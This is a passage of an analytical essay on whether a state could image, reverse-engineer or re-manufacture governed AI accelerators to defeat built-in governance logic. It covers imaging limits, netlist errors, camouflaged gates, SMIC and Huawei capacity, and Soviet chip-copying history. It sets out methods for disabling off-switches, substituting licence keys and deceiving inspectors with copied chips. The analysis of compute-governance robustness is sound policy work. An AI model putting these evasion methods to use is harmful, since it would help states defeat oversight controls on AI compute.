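*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024), from the US government laboratories NIST and Sandia, gives some idea of how hard this is without a synchrotron. It describes an X-ray machine small enough for an ordinary laboratory. An electron beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the chip, which gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide. The machine resolved 160 nm features in six layers of a 130 nm chip. It needed a billion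 useful X-ray photons and detected about 1,100 a second, which means more than ten days of exposure. Existing detector technology could make it 14 times faster, but the machine's resolution would still have to improve about tenfold to show an accelerator's finest wires.

### How many errors would remain

If the recognition software made only one error per million transistors, the H100's netlist would still contain 80,000 errors. The true rate could easily be worse. On the 28 nm chip, Puschner and colleagues' software raised one false alarm per 4,100 cells, or one per 20,000 to 40,000 transistors at 5 to 10 transistors per cell. However, a false alarm in a comparison is only roughly equivalent to an error in a netlist.

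Software can find some errors in the netlist itself. For instance, a wire that two gates drive at once is almost always a mistake, because the gates would short-circuit whenever their outputs differed. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that correcting such errors in the netlist may take less work than preventing them in the images.

Repetition should remove many of the remaining errors. The laboratory can photograph three chips and accept whatever appears in at least two of them. If errors are random and independent, this reduces an error rate of one per million to about one per 300 billion, which would probably leave none in the whole H100. The die's 144 copies of the same core allow a similar check within a single chip.

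Debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms in the 2023 test, and it would be in different places on another sample. But most of the other false alarms probably came from poor contrast or from cells that look alike, and those errors would recur on every sample. People would have to find and fix them, or the software would have to improve.

How much errors in the recovered design matter depends on what the state wants to do with it. A few thousand wrong gates will probably stop manufactured copies from working, but a laboratory that wants to know which wire to cut can tolerate that many, because nearly all of them will be elsewhere on the chip.

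### Recovering only the root of trust

If the root of trust covers 1 mm², a microscope that captures 5 nm pixels at 100 nanoseconds each would take just over an hour to photograph one layer and about 17 hours to photograph all 15. At the slower speed of the 2023 test, a single microscope would take a little over three weeks to photograph all 15 layers. The area would contain about 100 million transistors at the H100's average density, so an error rate of one per million would leave about 100 errors, few enough for an engineer to check by hand.

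Preparing the sample also becomes easier. Fyrbiak and colleagues point out that analysts who already know which region they want need to keep only that region flat.

To disable the off-switch, an attacker would have to image a little more than the root of trust, following the switch's signal wire from there to the arithmetic circuits. Long connections mostly use the wider wires in the upper layers, where coarser and quicker images are good enough.

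The laboratory has to recover the design only once per chip model. Every operator who edits a chip of that model can then use the same map, so the difficulty of recovery gives a large fleet very little protection.

Petrie's thousands of separate locks would force the attacker to photograph much more of the die. If the locks were all identical, they would not be especially hard to find, because once an analyst had identified one, template matching would find the others. Petrie suggests mixing several lock designs, which would require the analyst to identify an example of each.

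### Camouflaged gates

Designers can also make the photographs misleading by using camouflaged gates, which look the same under a microscope but do different things. In some versions, a few of the contacts inside a gate are dummies. In others, gates differ only in their doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts.

*Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) considers "covert gates" the best version. The designer uses doping to make some transistors permanently on or off, so a gate that looks like a two-input NAND may be an inverter that ignores one input. An attacker who trusts the image gets the function wrong and copies a connection that does nothing.

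An attacker who has a working chip can often resolve the ambiguity by testing it. Suppose a gate could be either NAND or NOR. If its inputs are 0 and 1, a NAND gate outputs 1 and a NOR gate outputs 0, so one test settles it. But the gate is connected to thousands of others, which makes it hard to test alone. The attacker therefore uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a large set of logical conditions, to find an input to the whole circuit for which two of the remaining interpretations would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the real chip, discards every interpretation that doesn't match the chip's output, and repeats.

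Twenty gates with three possible functions each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, but 32 tests are enough to find the right one if each test rules out half of those left.

Covert gates are harder to resolve because they look exactly like ordinary ones, so the attacker has to suspect every gate in the circuit. Fan, Rushevich and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable IP Mimicry* that nobody has reported reverse-engineering covert gates successfully. This is limited evidence that the gates are secure, because the researchers' own method depends on them and few people may have tried to reverse-engineer them.

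In *Designing with Deception*, Fan and colleagues also leave out some of a state laboratory's best tools. They assume that sensors will defeat optical attacks, and they do not consider side-channel measurements or deliberately induced faults. A transistor that is always on should conduct even when the chip has no power. IOActive used an ion beam to detect this kind of difference in conduction in the RP2350's antifuses, so a similar method might expose covert gates, although somebody would have to test it.

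The same research group has proposed disguising whole circuits. A security block could look like a USB controller so that an attacker ignores it, or a decoy could look like a cryptographic circuit and wipe the chip's data when attacked. The first version of the method could handle only about 200 logic elements at a time. The version in the later paper divides larger circuits into pieces and disguises each one.

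Camouflage would probably do more to stop a state from copying an accelerator than from disabling its governance logic. Copying the chip requires knowing what every gate does, whereas an attacker with an ion beam may not need to understand the licence check, as long as they can identify the wire that carries its result.

### What AI has changed

Older programs recognised wires by their brightness and cells by comparing them with a reference picture. Most recent research uses neural networks instead. These usually need many images labelled by hand, which takes a long time, so researchers also train them on artificial images generated from design files. One group adapted SAM, a general image-recognition model from Meta, to pictures of chips.

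The main weakness is that a network trained on one chip often does badly on another, because the shapes, materials and contrast differ. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants a general tool, but less so for a state that wants to copy one model of accelerator, since it can label a small part of that chip by hand and train the network on it.

Researchers also use AI to analyse netlists. Graph neural networks, which learn from the pattern of connections around each gate, can predict which gates belong to an adder or a multiplier. Most tests have used clean netlists, and some have used netlists without the optimisations that blur the boundaries between modules in real products.

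Karadağ and colleagues finished collecting papers in December 2025, and the AI tools they cover are specialised networks like these. General-purpose AI has improved greatly since then and is well suited to much of the remaining work. To understand an unknown block, an analyst traces signals, writes scripts, simulates the circuit, guesses what it does and checks the guess with a solver. An AI system can do all of this in software, and many copies can work on different blocks at once. The manual part of the job therefore probably takes much less human labour now, although a test on a large netlist would be better evidence than this argument.

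Karadağ and colleagues also expect that people will always have to correct some of the image recognition. That forecast now looks doubtful. But better software cannot restore a wire that the polisher removed, and it may fill the gap with a plausible but incorrect circuit.

### What academic papers say about states

Most chip-imaging papers that state a process node deal with chips made at 180 to 28 nm, nodes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. The most advanced chips in these papers use FinFETs, which four papers cover. None of these papers covers the latest transistors, which are gate-all-around. Another 39 papers don't state a node.

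The published work is also hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues found 30 sets of published code, images or other data, and could reproduce the key results for only seven. Of the other 23, five were no longer accessible, some had no results to test, and most of the failed attempts lacked something necessary, such as the original images, so this doesn't mean that the work was wrong.

These figures are good evidence about universities but very weak evidence about state laboratories. Only 10% of papers with defence funding or authors share their code and data, compared with 7% of those with industry authors and 19% of the rest. A laboratory that could recover a 5 nm design would have strong reasons to keep that secret. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it would miss most government reports and anything published only in Chinese.

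Secrecy can also hide failure. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't independently verify its contractors' results, because the tools and data are proprietary. A state may therefore have a worse netlist than it thinks, and might discover this only when it edits a chip or manufactures a copy.

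## Could a state's own foundry make the chip without its governance logic?

A state with a complete netlist of a governed accelerator would still have much work to do before it could manufacture the chip, because a netlist doesn't specify the physical layout or the manufacturing process. The foundry view depends on a state being able to do that work or avoid it by designing its own chip. China is the obvious test case because no other country under US chip controls has a foundry close to the required level.

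### Three ways to build an ungoverned chip

An exact copy of a chip's layout includes its governance logic. In 1980 East Germany began producing a copy of the Zilog Z80 processor that had the original's undocumented instructions and nearly all its bugs.

A re-engineered copy keeps most of the gates and connections but has a new layout drawn for the state's own foundry. Engineers can remove the governance logic while they redraw the rest.

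A native design starts from the state's own plans, though it may borrow ideas from the original chip, such as how that chip moves data between memory and the arithmetic circuits. It doesn't require the original's netlist and has no foreign governance logic to remove.

| What the state needs | Exact copy | Re-engineered copy | Native design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Nearly identical to the original | Its own | Its own |
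| Cell library | Copied with the layout | Its own, with a substitute for every original cell | Its own |
| Layout and timing | Copied | Redone | Done from scratch |
| Analogue circuits, such as high-speed links | Copied, and likely to fail if the transistors behave differently | Redesigned | Designed, or reused from earlier chips |
| Memory and packaging | Same type as the original | Anything that fits the redesigned connections | Whatever the state can get |
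| Firmware and software | The original, if the state can obtain it | Mostly the original, with changes | Its own |

### Why one foundry can't print another's design

A foundry makes a chip by projecting patterns onto silicon, one layer at a time. Designers draw those patterns for one manufacturing process. They use a library of standard cells that depends on how closely that process can pack transistors and wires.

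The finest wires on a 5 nm-class TSMC chip repeat about every 30 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives a minimum of 32.5 nm for the best process at SMIC, a Chinese foundry. SMIC's engineers couldn't just enlarge the whole layout by 8%, because the transistors and the other layers differ by other amounts. They would have to place and connect all the gates again using SMIC's own cells.

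Software automates most of that work, but the new layout changes the timing. At 1.7 GHz, a signal has about 0.6 nanoseconds to get from one register to the next. If the new transistors are slower or the wires are longer, some signals arrive late, and the engineers have to use stronger gates, move registers or slow the chip down. The original designers kept a list of paths that may take two or more clock cycles. That list isn't visible in the silicon, so the copiers would have to reconstruct it or waste effort speeding up paths that are already fast enough.

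Companies move their own designs between foundries. In 2015 Samsung and TSMC both made the A9 processor for Apple's iPhones, and the two versions differed in size. But Apple had the design's source code and help from both foundries, whereas someone copying a chip has an unlabelled netlist with errors in it.

Analogue circuits are harder to move to another foundry than logic. A logic gate only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so it tolerates small differences between transistors. A fast link between chips may send 100 gigabits a second over one pair of wires using four voltage levels, which leaves 20 picoseconds for each symbol. Designers tune such a circuit to the exact behaviour of one foundry's transistors. A state would probably do better to replace it with its own link, as Huawei already has.

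An H100 copy could also be only about 4% larger than the original. The H100's die is 814 mm², and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest possible die at about 850 mm². TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found SMIC's best process significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, so the full H100 probably wouldn't fit on one SMIC die. (The chips' density figures don't show otherwise. SMIC's 113 million transistors per square millimetre describes tightly packed logic, while the H100's 98 million is an average that includes sparser areas.) The copiers would then have to drop some of the cores or split the design across two dies, and enough such changes would amount to designing much of a new chip.

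### Leaving the governance logic out

To delete Petrie's locks, someone has to work out which gates check the licence and which do work the chip needs. A mistake could ruin a whole production run, and the state might not find out for months.

An engineer working on a design file still has big advantages over an operator with an ion beam. The engineer can fix the signal that means "licence valid" at 1 in every lock, and ordinary design software will then remove the gates that no longer do anything. The engineer can also simulate the result, easily undo mistakes and apply the change to all 10,000 locks at once. Every chip the foundry makes from that file will lack the licence check.

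The state might be able to leave the governance logic in place and replace only the public key used to check licences. Petrie's locks would store this key in mask ROM, so a foundry that makes its own masks could substitute a different key, and the state could then sign its own licences. It would have to find and replace the key in every lock. If the chip stores the key in fuses instead, the foundry could write a new key without changing the layout.

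Governance logic therefore adds little protection against a state that can manufacture the rest of the chip. Most of the design's protection comes from the difficulty of making such an advanced processor at all.

### Soviet and East German copies

The Soviet Union copied American chips from the early 1960s. One of its earliest projects was based on the Texas Instruments SN51x. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), making another such chip was easy, but building a factory for it was several orders of magnitude harder. Pilot production took from 1962 to 1965 to set up, and production didn't really begin until 1969.

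Later copies were also slow to arrive. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares six American processors with their Soviet counterparts and finds delays of four to seven years. The copy of Intel's 8086, for example, came six years after the original. Soviet engineers adapted the designs to their own manufacturing processes rather than copying them exactly. They often spread a processor over several chips, which the CIA attributed to weak manufacturing, since a single-chip processor is harder to make.

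The CIA thought that the Soviet Union made 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than the 60 million that the non-Communist world shipped in 1983. Low volume made it harder to improve the yield, the share of chips that work, because a factory finds the causes of its defects by making a lot of chips. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) says that working Soviet copies of American chips seldom approached the performance of the originals.

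Even a complete foreign factory didn't always solve the problem. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory. The plant was rated to make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. According to the CIA's 1985 report, the cause was the poor quality of the Soviet metals used in the plant, not the Japanese equipment.

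East Germany's copy of the MicroVAX processor shows that a copy can be technically impressive and still arrive too late. The American company DEC introduced the original, which had about 125,000 transistors, in 1985. Engineers in Erfurt began work on their version, the U80701, in 1986. A photograph on Chessprogramming wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt* shows the country's leader, Erich Honecker, receiving the chip on 14 August 1989. The computer that used it went into series production in 1990, the year East Germany ceased to exist. The H100 has about 640,000 times as many transistors as the MicroVAX processor.

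By then DEC had moved on to a faster chip, the CVAX. According to its designer's account in Bitsavers' *CVAX (1987)*, the team put the motto "VAX: When you care enough to steal the very best" in Cyrillic letters at the edge of the die. An intelligence agency had supplied the wording. Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents* records that government agents had told DEC about a diverted VAX that ran a Soviet missile complex. The Soviet Union was evidently smuggling whole computers as well as copying them.

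One common reason for copying was to run existing Western software, according to *Soviet PDP-11 Clones*, which describes Soviet versions of an earlier DEC computer. The Soviet Union also smuggled chipmaking tools. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* describes Western equipment and technology as very important, if not crucial, to Soviet progress in chip production.

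This history is good evidence that a copier needs more than a design, but weaker evidence about how long China would take. The CIA blamed many of the Soviet delays on central planning, secrecy and production quotas, whereas China's chip companies compete for customers and have bought foreign equipment openly for decades. But modern accelerators are far more complicated than anything in the CIA's comparison.

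### What SMIC can make in late 2026

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, its best process in mass production. Analysts at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis took the processor apart and counted 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's older N6 process, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators use a TSMC process with about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that the Kirin is also significantly less energy-efficient than global competitors' chips.

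SMIC's wires are now finer than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, where the wires repeat every 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner, who chose this comparison for their headline, call it true but cherry-picked. Intel could use wider wires because it moved the power wiring to the back of the chip.

SMIC makes its fine wires without the best lithography machines, the tools that project the patterns. It uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Even with water between the lens and the silicon (immersion), one exposure can at best print lines that repeat about every 76 nm. To make finer lines, the factory deposits material along both sides of each printed line and then removes the original, leaving two lines in its place. The lines then repeat every 38 nm, which is still too wide for N+3, so the factory has to double them again. Each round needs extra steps, and each step can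 add defects or misalign the pattern.

Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerator. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer.

Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would be perfect, and the same formula gives about 35% for 400 mm² dies. In 2026 Huawei cut the size of its accelerator dies from about 665 to 400 mm² and put two in each package, probably for this reason. Soviet engineers had made a similar choice when they split processors over several chips. Huawei would lose the advantage of smaller dies if it copied the H100's very large one,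 although it could still use dies with a few broken cores, as Nvidia does.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced processes would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That is a fair amount of capacity, but Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider it a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Every wafer used for a copied accelerator would be one fewer for the 15 chipmakers competing for that capacity.

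*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. These figures show strong demand, but they are weak evidence about how many advanced accelerators SMIC can produce, because it makes many kinds of chips.

### Lithography and export controls

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. As Ansari notes, US export controls cover these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. Epoch AI expects these controls to keep SMIC at roughly 5 nm-class density or worse until at least the end of the decade.

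China is developing its own EUV machines, but they are far from ready. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a prototype 15-watt light source in October. ASML's production machines passed 250 watts years ago, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, but experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

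One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. China also announced a DUV machine several years ago, and Ahn says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. That objection may now be weaker. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use in July.

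James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and says that China's EUV prototype has not made any chips. SMIC will therefore probably depend on its imported machines for years.

### How many accelerators Huawei makes

China can make less by itself than Huawei's recent sales suggest. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect.

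Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. It performs about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI compares the two companies' total output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
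| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028 | About 1 million, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Nearly 100 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. The real difference is probably larger, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory Huawei's main bottleneck, whereas Liang and Li emphasise SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies will make enough of this memory for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that a Chinese company could supply. These 990,000 chips come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The other half-million Ascends depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

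Huawei's next Ascend chip, the 960DT, should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of the original plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Huawei would still need memory for the chips. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

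### What this means for the foundry view

China already makes accelerators that no foreign regulator can switch off. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 100,000 H100s roughly every six weeks, so a lock on a fleet of that size would take away some of China's computing power but wouldn't stop it from training large models.

Locks would matter more if China imported governed chips in large numbers. Even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei makes. If China came to rely on those imports, it would lose most of its new computing power if the chips stopped working. The foundry view is right that China can get ungoverned chips, but they can't yet replace governed ones.

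That could change before governed chips become common, which is unlikely before the early 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would be producing more than half as much computing power by 2030 as Nvidia is producing this year. Its chips would probably still be three to four years behind Nvidia's, but a country that makes millions of adequate accelerators has much less reason to fear an off-switch in governed chips.

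### When copying would be the better choice

A state that can mass-produce a copied H100 can also mass-produce its own accelerator, and both would draw on the same supply of wafers and memory. Copying would make sense only if it gave the state something its own design didn't.

Software compatibility is the most plausible reason to copy a chip, as it was for the Soviet Union. Developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A faithful copy of an Nvidia chip might run existing programs from the start.

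But a state can get part of this benefit without copying the circuits. Huawei added hardware to the Ascend 950 that supports the way CUDA programs divide up their work, which should make those programs easier to adapt to the chip. A copy would also need Nvidia's firmware and driver software, and Nvidia could try to make future versions of that software reject copied chips.

Copying might also use scarce memory more efficiently. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory have 96 GB each. That memory would be enough for at most 290,000 H100 copies with 80 GB each. If the copies matched the original's speed, they would provide up to 290,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 120,000 from the Ascends. That would still be little more than 1% of Nvidia's output, and Huawei could get the same benefit by designing a chip with more arithmetic circuits per gigabyte.

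Saving design time seems a weaker reason. A netlist saves engineers from inventing an architecture, but they still have to do most of the physical design and testing. Fifteen Chinese companies already design AI chips, so China does not appear to lack designers.

A state might instead copy the chip to deceive inspectors. Baker and colleagues want verification to check declared data centres and rule out hidden ones. A state could put copied chips without working governance logic in a declared data centre, where an Ascend would look out of place. Each copy would also need a key from a genuine chip, perhaps one the laboratory had destroyed to extract the key. Inspectors could take a few chips away and compare their layouts with the manufacturer's design, but Baker and colleagues list a method for such comparisons among the problems researchers still have to solve.

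### How the delays compare

| Route | What has to happen first | What is known about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Native design | Nothing new, since Huawei already sells Ascends | Performance is three to four years behind Nvidia's |
| Smuggling | The state finds sellers and gets the chips past customs | No development time, but a governed chip may arrive locked |
| Circuit editing | A laboratory finds the right wires and practises on spare chips | About a year for 100,000 chips with a dozen machines, if each chip needs one hour-long edit; impractical at 5,000 edits |
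| Re-engineered copy | Engineers recover the netlist, redo the layout, and test and correct the first chips | Four to seven years for the Soviet processors; no public example for a modern accelerator |

Copying looks like the slowest route in most cases. If it took as long as the Soviet copies did, the copied chip would be no more up to date than Huawei's own chips, and quite possibly less so. Production would then take another eight months, as it does for an Ascend. Editing could unlock a fleet of existing chips much sooner, but only if the locks have a single weak point. If they don't, copying becomes more attractive relative to editing, but Huawei's own chips would still be available sooner.

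Parts can be smuggled too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will put smuggled memory into about 80,000 accelerators in 2026. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Buying chips legally would be easier than any of these, when it's allowed. In December 2025 the US government announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, described it as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's market share in China has dropped to zero. A state can't count on buying chips if either government may block the sale.

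### What would settle it

Teardowns of Huawei's next few Ascend chips would show how much China can make by itself. If the dies and the high-bandwidth memory were both Chinese-made, and Huawei was selling millions of these chips a year, the foundry view would be much stronger. The output of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would be an earlier sign. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT reaches those levels a year early, Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei are probably too low.

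A chip company could test the copying route. It could take the netlist of one of its older accelerators, remove the names, add a realistic number of errors, and give it to engineers who had never seen the design. They would have to produce a working version at a different foundry, without the original source code. If a good team needed more than four years, a state would do better to wait for Huawei's next chip.
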